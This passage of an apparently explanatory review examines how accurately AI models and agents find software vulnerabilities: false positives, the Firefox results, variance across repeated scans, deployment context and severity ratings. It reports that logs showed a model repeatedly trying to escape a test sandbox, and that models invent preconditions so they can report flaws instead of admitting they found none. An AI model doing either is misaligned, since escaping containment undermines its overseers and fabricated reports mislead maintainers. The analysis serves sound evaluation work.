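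### What caused the false findings

Two researchers drew up a list of causes from warnings they had read, and Codex then assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false findings. The researchers checked 425 of these assignments by hand and agreed with 88%.

| Cause | All tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmless operation as relevant to security | 63% | 42% |
| Fails to follow the code into other functions or files | 15% | 19% |
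| Overlooks a check, a cleaning step or the release of a resource | 9% | 18% |
| Follows a sequence of steps that the program cannot take | 7% | 15% |
| Ignores conditions that rule the path out | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |

The 63% is weak evidence about present-day agents. IRIS running GPT-4 accounts for 44% of the findings in that row. It made mistakes such as treating `Map.put()`, a Java function that stores a value in a table in memory, as a dangerous place for untrusted data to end up. The researchers also considered this category first and stopped at the first cause that applied, so a warning that started from a harmless operation and also overlooked a safety check would count only in the first row.

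Claude Code's errors were more varied. One of its false findings was a memory leak in the Linux kernel. A function allocated memory, ran into an error and returned without releasing it, but its caller detected the failure and ran a cleanup routine that released the memory. Claude Code had access to the caller and still missed the cleanup, so access to the whole project doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the relevant code.

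A model-based tool made a different kind of error when it scanned the text editor Vim, reporting a flaw that no copy of Vim could have. Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and each copy contains only one of them. The model matched the first of two consecutive calls to the Haiku function and the second to the Windows function.

Rule-based tools can give false warnings when a project has unwritten conventions. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings on GPAC, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them were about missing checks for whether certain functions returned an empty result. The programmers had left out these checks because those functions never return an empty result in GPAC. RepoAudit could infer this convention from the surrounding code and avoided these warnings.

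Codex had only nine false findings, too few to show a pattern. One was a problem that did not fit the type of flaw Codex was supposed to look for.

The agents were cheap to run. Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, and each took about 15 minutes. Claude Code was cheaper per warning, at $1.77 against $2.93, but Codex was cheaper per real flaw, at about $3.70 against $8.30. Some of the research systems cost much more or took much longer. RepoAudit cost $1,248 for one project with an older model, and LLMDFA took more than a day on an average Java project. The rule-based tools had no model fees and averaged from under a minute to about an hour per project.

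### Semgrep's test on web applications

Both agents did worse in an earlier test by Semgrep, a scanner vendor. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) covers 11 large open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since replaced. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running software.

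Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, 14% of its findings, and Codex found 21, or 18%. About 20 of the flaws were of high severity. (Semgrep calls these percentages "true positive rates", a term that usually means recall. They are precisions.)

| Type of flaw | Real findings, Claude Code | Real findings, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around login or permission checks | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Opening other users' records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
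| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server send requests to an address the attacker chooses | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Running an attacker's script in another user's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All | 46 of 330 | 21 of 115 |

Semgrep concludes that the agents were good at understanding context but bad at following data through a program. The SQL injection results support the second finding, as the agents lost track of data that passed through several layers of code and flagged hard-coded text as a risk. Claude Code often recommended a parameterised query where the existing query was already safe. Semgrep counted these recommendations as false positives but considered some of them useful hardening. Other proposed fixes broke working code, for example by converting special characters twice.

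The evidence that Claude Code is good at finding flaws that expose other users' records is weaker. This was its best category, with 13 real findings out of 59. But all ten such findings in one application were real, and all seven in another were false. If the ten come from the main test, as they seem to, only 3 of its 49 findings in the other applications were real, and one badly protected application could account for most of its apparent strength.

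The prompt may also have lowered precision. Semgrep told the agents that people had already reported several flaws of the type in question and asked for all of them, even though some of the applications may have had none. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that agents need a static analysis engine. Its own analyser did no better in the comparison of eleven tools, where at least 93% of its warnings were false, although that test used only a selection of its standard rules.

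The difference between Codex's 18% in 2025 and its 80% in the later comparison doesn't measure progress, because the languages, types of flaw, prompts and people judging the findings all differed. Semgrep's results also varied from run to run on the same code.

### Firefox

Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser are hard to find because its developers have spent two decades reviewing the code and testing it with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something crashes. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6 still found 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

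The Anthropic team first had the model reproduce flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its browser. It did well, but it might have read about those flaws during training, so the team then had it look for new ones in the current version. They started with the part of the browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error there, and three researchers confirmed it before sending it to Mozilla. By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

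A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash or being sure it mattered for security. The team eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Anthropic credits much of the success to what it calls task verifiers, tools that let the model test whether it has achieved its goal and try again if it hasn't.

Only 22 of the 112 reports, or 20%, described vulnerabilities. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the remaining 90 or so as non-security issues. If those count as false positives, the rate is 80%, only slightly below Claude Code's 86% in Semgrep's test. Yet Mozilla was pleased with the reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that the other 90 were still bugs, most of which are now fixed. Some were failed internal checks, which fuzzers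 also find, while others were logic errors that fuzzers had never caught. Each report included a small test case, so engineers could quickly reproduce the problem instead of working out from a description whether it existed.

Precision would be much lower if a bug counted as real only when it could be turned into a working attack. When the Anthropic team asked Opus 4.6 to do this with the submitted bugs, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. However, Mozilla generally doesn't try to build an attack before it rates a bug, and it assumes that certain kinds of memory error are exploitable with enough effort.

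Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a newer Anthropic model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug, and a moderate rating means that the victim would have to do something unusual. The low category includes crashes that do no real harm, so a strict count of vulnerabilities might exclude those 11. Some of the bugs were very old, including a 20-year-old bug in the code that transforms XML documents.

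Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found the other 382 itself. Its AI pipeline found 271 of those and about two thirds of the remaining 111, or around four fifths of the month's fixes.

Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read high-risk code without running it, but this produced too many false positives to be practical at scale. In the newer system, an agent receives one file, assumes it contains a bug, and writes and runs tests to trigger it. That assumption is often false, like the premise of Semgrep's prompt, but a failed test can reveal this before an engineer sees a report. The models had also improved a great deal, and Mozilla credits both changes without separating their effects.

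Neither Mozilla nor Anthropic says how many candidates the system discarded. It must have discarded many, because Mozilla's engineers saw in the logs many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier change to the browser's design had closed. The 271 bugs are what remained after filtering, so they don't show what share of the model's initial candidates were real.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since identified 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested repairs, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Fixing real flaws also takes work. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026).

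Counts of published vulnerabilities are a poor guide to this growth. Many vulnerabilities receive a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue, but software makers don't have to request one for a flaw they find themselves. For Firefox 150, Mozilla put 316 internally discovered bugs under three CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each such bug. The same number of discoveries would now look like a hundredfold increase in vulnerabilities.

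### Many discoveries and low precision

A scanner can find hundreds of real flaws even if most of its reports are false, because the number of flaws it finds grows with the amount of code it scans and its precision does not. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A scanner with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% would find 50 of the vulnerable functions but also flag 999 safe ones, so its precision would be under 5%.

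At 23 minutes each, checking all the findings would take about 400 hours of work, or eight hours for each real flaw. The makers of a browser with hundreds of millions of users might gladly spend that time, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library in the evenings probably could not.

Suppose the scanner must also produce a working test for each finding before reporting it. It succeeds for 40 of the real flaws and wrongly appears to succeed for 10 false ones, so the developers receive 50 reports, 80% of them real. The model's initial findings are no more accurate than before, but the developers never see most of the false ones. A company could truthfully publish only the 40 confirmed flaws, but readers would learn nothing about the other 1,009 findings.

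How well such a filter works depends on the type of flaw. Many of the Firefox bugs are memory errors, which a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects automatically when the program runs. When one customer opens another customer's order, the program runs normally and produces no comparable alert, and only its owners can say whether that customer was supposed to have access. Semgrep's researchers had to test most findings of this type by hand, and many that had looked correct turned out to be false. The Firefox results are strong evidence that models can find memory errors in a large C++ program when they can run it, but much weaker evidence of how precise they will be on a web application's permission checks.

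## What do the models miss, and how much do repeated scans differ?

Someone can check a flaw that a scanner reports, but an empty report doesn't show whether the code is sound or the scanner missed something. Users can learn what a rule-based analyser overlooks because it gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model can find a flaw in one scan of unchanged code and miss it in the next.

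### Why two scans of the same code differ

A model picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so two scans follow the same path only if every choice comes out the same. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, shows that if each choice has at most a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, two scans of 5,000 choices each will match throughout less than 1% of the time. Developers can lower the model's *temperature*, which controls how often it picks less likely continuations, but the number of choices affects the odds of a match far more.

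Scans that take different paths can still produce similar reports. *Agentic Security* recommends using ordinary code to merge duplicates, sort the findings and assign severity. These steps make two reports look more alike, but they can't recover a flaw that one of the scans missed.

An agent's early choices also affect which files it reads. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a coding agent pursues one hypothesis at a time and fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, after covering a small part of a real project. It then has to work from a condensed version of what it has read, which leaves out details. In Cloudflare's early tests, after an hour the agent would lose track of bugs it had already found.

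Some empty reports come from technical failures. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found that error messages from a model's provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so a failed run could look like a successful one with no findings. Its system now reruns any search that finds nothing.

Cloudflare's first tool was a set of instructions, about 450 lines long, for auditing one project in a single session. One run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and those were mostly the simpler ones. Cloudflare gives no counts for this comparison. It also declines to estimate what share of all bugs its current system misses, but says repeated runs keep finding new ones.

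### How often a model finds the same flaw again

Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, measured how much repeated scans differ on 50 publicly known vulnerabilities. They ran 50 models ten times each on every vulnerability, for 25,000 trials in total. The best model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities per run.

The 53% figure comes from flaws that the researchers chose because models found them in some runs and missed them in others, so it doesn't estimate recall on ordinary code. It would be higher if the set also included flaws that every model finds, and lower if it included flaws that none finds.

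The results also varied more than independent coin tosses would, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in each run. If the runs are independent, it should find the flaw four, five or six times out of ten about two thirds of the time. With overdispersion, results near zero or ten are more common, because some flaws are harder or easier than average for a particular model. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found the same pattern on mathematics problems and agent tasks.

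The study measures overdispersion with a parameter κ, where a lower κ means more overdispersion. In the usual formula, the variance of the number of successes in n runs is 1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1) times what it would be if the runs were independent and had the same chance of success. The study's κ of about 6.8 roughly doubles the variance over ten runs.

This affects how many missed flaws repeated scans can catch. If a model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw and the runs are independent, three runs will all miss a given flaw 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If it instead finds half of the flaws 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, an average run still finds half of the flaws, but three runs together miss 47% of all flaws. The table shows the share of flaws that every run misses in these two cases and in a third that uses the study's κ.

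| Number of runs | Even chance for every flaw | Average chance of 50%, κ = 6.8 | Half found 98% of the time, half 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 41% |

Results on real code are probably worse than those in the middle column, where κ comes from a set of flaws chosen because models sometimes find them. That selection also makes repeated scanning look more effective than it usually would be. Even so, repeated scans with the strongest model cost $41 to reach an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 flaws. A mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1, presumably because each model missed different flaws.

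The three researchers work at AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISLE team tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that were not selected for varied results. Each model scanned the relevant files four times, with and without a written briefing about the code. When a model found a flaw at all, it missed it in at least one of the four scans 62% of the time. On average, a single scan found 68% of what four scans found.

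Using several models helped slightly more than repeating scans with one. Four scans by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one scan by each of the four leading models would find about 68. Recall would probably be lower for unknown flaws in a whole project, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine and used only flaws that AISLE's AI system had already discovered.

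A model can find the same share of flaws each time a set of scans is repeated, even when its individual results change. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find one known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and running each combination three times. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 35% of attempts in each of the three rounds, but for a given plugin and prompt, its three results agreed only about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, at 95%, partly because it repeatedly missed the same flaws.

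### What repeated scans add

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, describe an IBM scanner that uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in a program, then has a model judge each one. They ran it ten times with GPT-5 mini on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, and the model judged the same 8,115 places each time. Each run produced 125 to 147 findings, but the ten runs together produced 243 different ones. Only 56 of these appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. On average, a second run added 32 new findings and a third added 18.

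The model classified these places in small batches, and classifications within a batch tended to change together between runs. The 509 places it classified as a bug in one run and a false alarm in another came from only 153 of the 1,345 batches. One mistake could therefore affect several findings.

Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. A typical run reported one of them, and all ten runs together reported four. Sixteen of the 21 never reached the model, so running it again could not find them. The scanner's rules did not select 14 of these, and an automatic filter removed the other two.

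Repeating a scan also adds false findings. If a scanner flags a safe function with probability f in each independent run, the probability that at least one of k runs flags it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. In the earlier example of a program with 100,000 functions, one scan gave 50 real findings and 999 false ones. Three independent scans would give about 88 real findings and 2,967 false ones, so precision would fall from 4.8% to 2.9%.

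In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in practice when they scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times with each of five Claude configurations. They compared the results with those of a rule-based analyser made by their company, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five scans, while 80 of the 161 extra findings appeared in only one. Based on these counts, running five scans instead of one would increase the distinct extra findings from about 71 to 161 but add no more than about 19 matching ones.

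The matching rules probably exaggerate the contrast. A finding matched the analyser's if it named the same type of flaw, but two extra findings counted as the same only if they also gave the same file and line. One problem reported at two neighbouring lines would therefore count as two one-off reports.

Some of the extra findings were also real. In one project, all 25 scans reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed, and the company considers the miss a likely gap in its product. But agreement between scans does not prove that a finding is real. In another project, all 25 reported SQL injection in a function that only prints the command and never sends it to a database.

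### Prompt structure and missing verdicts

The same model can give different results on the same code when the structure of the instructions or the format of the answer changes. In *PromptAudit*, Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 6,074 code samples, about half of them vulnerable, and asked them to label each one SAFE or VULNERABLE. The researchers tried five prompt templates, including a plain instruction, one with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

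With the plain instruction, Google's Gemma 7B flagged 6% of the vulnerable samples and 5% of the safe ones. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 42% and 44%. The template changed the flagging threshold without helping the model tell the two kinds of code apart. Across all the models, recall ranged from 6% to 86%, while precision mostly stayed near 50%, which is what guessing would give. (Suggestive wording can change verdicts too, but these templates mainly differed in structure.)

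A program then extracted a label from each answer. It looked for SAFE or VULNERABLE alone on the required line, then for a phrase such as "final answer", then for related words anywhere in the text. If the words conflicted, it recorded no verdict. In a test on 1,232 samples, moving the verdict from the first line to the last raised the average share of answers with no verdict from 9% to 33%. One likely cause is that Camarato and colleagues limited answers to 250 tokens (pieces of words), so a model that explained itself first could reach the limit before giving a verdict.

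The researchers counted a missing verdict on vulnerable code as a missed flaw. In everyday use, a missing verdict could easily go unnoticed, because a tool that displays only code labelled VULNERABLE would show nothing for these samples, just as it would for safe code.

Taking a majority vote over five answers left 55% of samples without a verdict. The researchers attribute this to split votes, but five votes between two labels cannot tie, so many individual answers must have been unreadable. On the 1,232 samples, voting left about 8% without a verdict. Other results also changed between the two sets. For example, CodeLlama's F1 with one template was 0.36 on the full set and 0.63 on the smaller one, under the same stated settings. The study is good evidence that templates and formats can change the labels, but not that any one template is best, especially for today's much larger models.

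### Which flaws the models miss most

In *HoF-Bench*, detection depended more on the programming language than on the type of flaw. After four scans with a briefing, the median model had found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. The gap remained among login and permission flaws alone, where an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw and 3.0 found each C flaw. A few other misses came from a filtering step that discarded correct findings.

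Several frontier models had high recall on single C functions, but they only had to name the right type of flaw. *HoF-Bench* required a finding to identify the faulty code, the cause, what the attacker controls and the harm. The researchers suspect that C was harder because its flaws often depend on data that many functions build up, while in a web application one file usually shows where untrusted input arrives. Larger source files were also harder, even within C.

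Models also tend to miss flaws that involve a sequence of events. Wu and colleagues ran several scanners on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and checked the results against 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed. The best configuration found 33, and all the scanners together found 43. The 21 they all missed include the reuse of a value that must be different for every encrypted message. This mistake is visible only across successive messages, so no single line of code looks dangerous. Dahiya and colleagues also found samples that every model they tested failed on, including some where models confused weak encryption with hard-coded passwords.

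Models can also stop too early when they see a safety check. All six models in the WordPress test missed one flaw in all 90 attempts. The plugin made visitors' text safe to display but then edited it again in a way that undid the protection. Neef and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible. Some models may also have dismissed the flaw because it requires an option that is off by default.

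In Snyk's test, the Claude models found every command injection and SQL injection that the company's analyser had reported. They found only about half of the flaws that let a visitor reach forbidden files, and between 8% and 48% of the missing limits on resource use. They often reported one example of a repeated flaw and left out the rest. Because the test used the findings of Snyk's own product as the correct answers, some of the apparent misses may be issues that the models left out as too minor to report.

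In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues directly tested the effect of repeated flaws on 20,000 files with zero to nine vulnerabilities each. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters gave a complete and correct list for 96% of JavaScript files with one flaw, but for only 5% of those with nine. Nearly everything it reported in the nine-flaw files was still correct, so its errors there were mostly missed flaws. If a report lists only one flaw, a developer who fixes it has little reason to assume that the rest of the file is safe.

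## Do the models consider how software is deployed?

Even a scanner that reads every file can misjudge whether code is safe, because safety depends partly on how the code is deployed. For example, many organisations put a separate server, or *proxy*, in front of a website to check visitors' passwords. The proxy then passes on each request with an extra line, or *header*, that names the user. The website trusts this header, which is safe as long as every request goes through the proxy and the proxy removes any such header that a visitor adds. If visitors can also reach the website directly, the same website code lets them log in as anyone by writing the header themselves.

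The security policies of Django, a Python framework for building websites, hold whoever deployed the site responsible for the second arrangement. Django also offers functions that pass a programmer's own SQL to the database, and its documentation makes the programmer responsible for cleaning any text that comes from visitors. If the programmer skips this step, the site has an SQL injection flaw, but Django is working as documented.

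The severity of a vulnerability also depends on the privileges needed to exploit it. Crashing a Linux computer is a serious attack if an ordinary user can do it, but less serious if only an administrator can, because an administrator can already switch the machine off.

### Reports that assume an earlier breach

*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), by a web framework developer who writes as defnull, describes four reports that each depend on something having already gone wrong elsewhere.

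| Reported problem | Assumed condition | Boundary that the condition breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A server that hands out files from a public folder could reveal the computer's list of user accounts | Someone has put a link to that list in the public folder | The site's operator decides what goes into the folder |
| A function that adds headers to web pages could let an attacker insert extra ones | The application passes visitors' text straight to the function, and the web server also sends on characters that the standard forbids | The application checks its input, and the server follows the standard |
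| A forged cookie could run code on the server | The secret key that signs the cookies has leaked | Only the operator has the key |
| Malformed text could cause an error in an internal function and disrupt the service | Something calls the function directly, without the checks that normally surround it | Outsiders can reach the software only through its public functions |

In defnull's view, the models ignore a program's threat model and invent conditions so that they can report a vulnerability instead of reporting that they found nothing. This happens most often, defnull says, when someone explicitly asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

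The four cases show that such reports exist, but they are weak evidence about how often models behave this way or why. They come from one maintainer, who gives no counts and sees only the reports people chose to send, not the scans that found nothing.

Linux developers have had similar experiences. According to guidance that Tarreau (2026) and others discussed on the kernel's mailing list, many AI-generated reports show no understanding of the kernel's threat model and dwell on theoretical consequences. But humans evidently make this mistake too. According to the kernel's guide to security bugs, which covers reports in general, most of the bugs that the security team receives are ordinary ones that reporters misclassified because they did not know the threat model.

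### Flaws that matter in combination

A flaw that needs a precondition can still be dangerous if another flaw supplies that precondition. *ChainAgent* (2026) presents a system that looks for such combinations in PHP web applications. For each flaw, it records what an attacker would need beforehand and what the attacker would gain. If a precondition is unmet, the system searches the code again for another flaw that could meet it. The researchers also tested a version that finished its search before it looked for combinations. That version could miss parts of a chain, and 78% of the links it proposed between flaws were correct, compared with 86% for the full system.

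This is a good reason for a scanner to track conditional flaws during its search, but a weaker reason to report each one to a maintainer as a separate vulnerability, because the value comes from finding the rest of the chain.

Of defnull's four cases, the cookie report most deserves attention. Someone who steals the signing key can forge cookies and pose as other users, whatever format the cookies use. But the server in the report read them with a Python tool that can run code while it loads data, so the same theft could give the attacker control of the whole server. A safer format would limit the damage. Security engineers call this *defence in depth*, adding layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to total loss. The report about the public folder is much less useful, because the server is meant to hand out the files in that folder.

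defnull accepts part of this argument. If a report describes a real bug that could make another common bug much worse, the maintainers should fix it, but usually through a public issue without a CVE. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, take a similar position in Node.js' *Security* policy. They want to hear privately about functions that programmers could easily misuse, and they often improve them, although they do not consider the resulting flaws to be vulnerabilities in Node.js. These disputes are therefore often about the label and the urgency, and both sides may agree that the code should change.

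### What written policies settle

A project can avoid many such arguments by publishing its threat model. The Linux kernel's threat model, which its developers drafted in 2026, lists the protections the kernel provides, such as keeping one user's files safe from another user. A bug that breaks one of these protections is a vulnerability, unless an attacker must first break another protection to exploit it. The developers call that kind of bug a "weakness" and handle it like any other bug.

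Rules like these would settle all four of defnull's cases. The cookie report would be a weakness under the kernel's rule. Django's policy excludes attacks that rely on an application failing to clean its input, as in the header report, and attacks that call internal functions directly. Node.js's policy treats the file system it runs on as trusted, so a dangerous link in a folder would be the operator's responsibility.

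But policies differ between projects. Node.js treats a flaw in an experimental feature like any other flaw, whereas the kernel's threat model excludes features marked experimental. Django accepts flaws that require an uncommon configuration option but rates them low. A model with excellent general knowledge of security would still get some of these cases wrong unless it had read the project's policy.

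Django's security team rejects reports of attacks that need a web address or header larger than 8,000 bytes, because production servers refuse such requests. Django's built-in development server does not enforce that limit, so an agent that tests its findings there could produce a proof of concept that causes a real crash but that the team would dismiss.

Some rules are easy to build into a test. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in browsers and Linux, runs each Linux attack with the privileges that the threat model gives the attacker. If an ordinary user is supposed to be able to trigger the bug, a crash that requires administrator rights earns no credit.

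Other rules need interpretation. The kernel's threat model entitles local users to a "fair share" of the computer's resources. One reader of the draft objected that this could make a security bug of any unfairness in how the kernel divides processor time. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied that the phrase applied "within reason" and that reporters should use their best judgement.

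### Experiments with added context

If models err because they lack information, giving them more should help. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) comes closest to testing this with deployment information. Four models scanned about 150 files of a program that forwards requests to various AI providers. Its flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have read about them.

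The models received a detailed prompt, either alone or with extra material. One version added excerpts from the project's documentation, configuration and deployment files. Another added a map of which functions call which. Each model then reviewed its own findings and discarded those it no longer classified as vulnerabilities. A model from a different family reviewed the remaining findings, and the researchers tried to confirm them with proofs of concept. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs. The figures in brackets are the share of remaining findings that later checks rejected or could not confirm.

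| Model | Prompt alone | With documents and configuration | With a map of function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 (6.5%) | 84.0 (6.6%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 (11.2%) | 69.0 (16.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 (28.4%) | 31.5 (14.8%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 (20.8%) | 17.5 (17.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

The documents made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. They appear to have more than halved GLM's confirmed findings, but GLM's runs cost $70.80 each with the prompt alone and $13.30 with the documents. Composer's runs cost $19.90 and $6.70 respectively. Both models probably did much more work in the runs without documents, which could explain most of the difference in findings.

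Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise a different comparison, in which the detailed prompt with the map of function calls nearly doubled Gemma's confirmed findings and raised GLM's by 38% over a much shorter prompt. This result combines the effects of a better prompt and added context. Only Gemma found more when the map was added to the detailed prompt.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether models can use deployment information, for two reasons. First, the detailed prompt told the models that a login check in a proxy or firewall in front of the program was insufficient protection on its own, so a model that followed its instructions had to discount part of the deployment context. Second, no maintainer judged the findings, and Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that the program's owners might accept some of the confirmed flaws as risks or already block them with defences outside the code.

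Other experiments have given models only more code as context. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that models were not consistently more accurate when they were also shown the functions that call a piece of code or are called by it. In one set of 12 comparisons, only three differences were statistically significant, and in all three the model did better with less context.

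*ChainVul* (2026) reported F1 scores 7.5% to 13% higher when models received the code that connects a flaw to its root cause than when they saw only the code around the repair. In *Mono* (2025), added context raised F1 by 3% to 15% and the share of patched pairs that models judged correctly by 1.5% to 7.2%.

How the extra code was selected probably explains much of the disagreement. *ChainVul* works backward from known flaws, so it can include the relevant functions and leave out the rest. A scanner looking for unknown flaws can't select code this way, so its extra context will contain more irrelevant code, which may distract the model.

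None of these studies gave the models a written threat model. OpenAI's scanner uses one that users can edit. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model describes where untrusted input enters, what the program assumes about logins, which data and actions are sensitive, and what the team wants the scanner to review first. During the scanner's trial period, OpenAI reduced the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and false positives by more than 50%.

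These improvements are large, but OpenAI does not say how much the threat model contributed. The company was also improving the scanner in other ways, and the scanner's tests of its own findings can also remove false positives. The scanner writes the first draft of the threat model from the code, so a fact missing from the code, such as a firewall in front of the program, is included in the threat model only if somebody adds it.

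### Severity ratings

A model that knows little about deployment may correctly identify a flaw but misjudge its severity. Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight judgments into a score from 0 to 10. These include whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something, and how far the attack exposes or alters data.

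In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They compared these scores with the ones the software's makers and the reporters had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level, such as medium or high, for 50% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%.

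Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one scored 91% too high. Another scored 48% too low, so the bias was not universal. When the prompt included an example report, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score requires evidence that no such route exists, which a report seldom contains.

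The models in this test were old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the scores treated as correct are open to dispute. Feng and colleagues compared four of the Huntr scores with those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and three differed. For one flaw, which let someone change an account's e-mail address without a password, Huntr's published score was 8.1 and the database's was 3.5.

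More detail does not always improve a report. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had models rate over 31,000 vulnerabilities from short descriptions and recommended giving the models richer context. The Huntr reports contain far more detail, but their writers usually earn more when the severity is higher and often describe harm that the flaw might lead to.

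Newer models still tend to overrate severity, although they are much better at finding real flaws. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 open-source findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were overrated, about three times the number of false findings (165). The check covered only findings rated high or critical, so it could not reveal ratings that were too low.

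Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) found errors in both directions in a smaller sample, with 13 of 27 ratings too high and one too low. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, relays a more favourable figure from Anthropic. Experts who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The two sets of reports may have come from different software or covered different ranges of severity, so the figures do not necessarily conflict, but they do show that no single error rate describes the model.

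Catanzaro (2026), who receives vulnerability reports as a developer of the GNOME desktop for Linux, describes a similar pattern in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*. He considers most AI-generated reports pretty good by now but finds that they often exaggerate the severity.

### Missing information and ignored information

These errors could arise because the model lacks a fact about deployment, or because it has the fact but gives it too little weight. Providing more documents would help only in the first case.

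Vulnerability reports sometimes omit facts about deployment that affect severity. Galea Curmi and Wilde attribute part of the exaggerated severity in their study to defences that the models could not see. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a small follow-up with two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which this time could answer "undetermined" to any of the eight CVSS questions. On all three reports about software libraries, both models gave that answer for the attacker's location and the privileges required. Both depend on the application that uses the library, which the reports did not describe. So the models could identify missing information, which a single severity score would have hidden.

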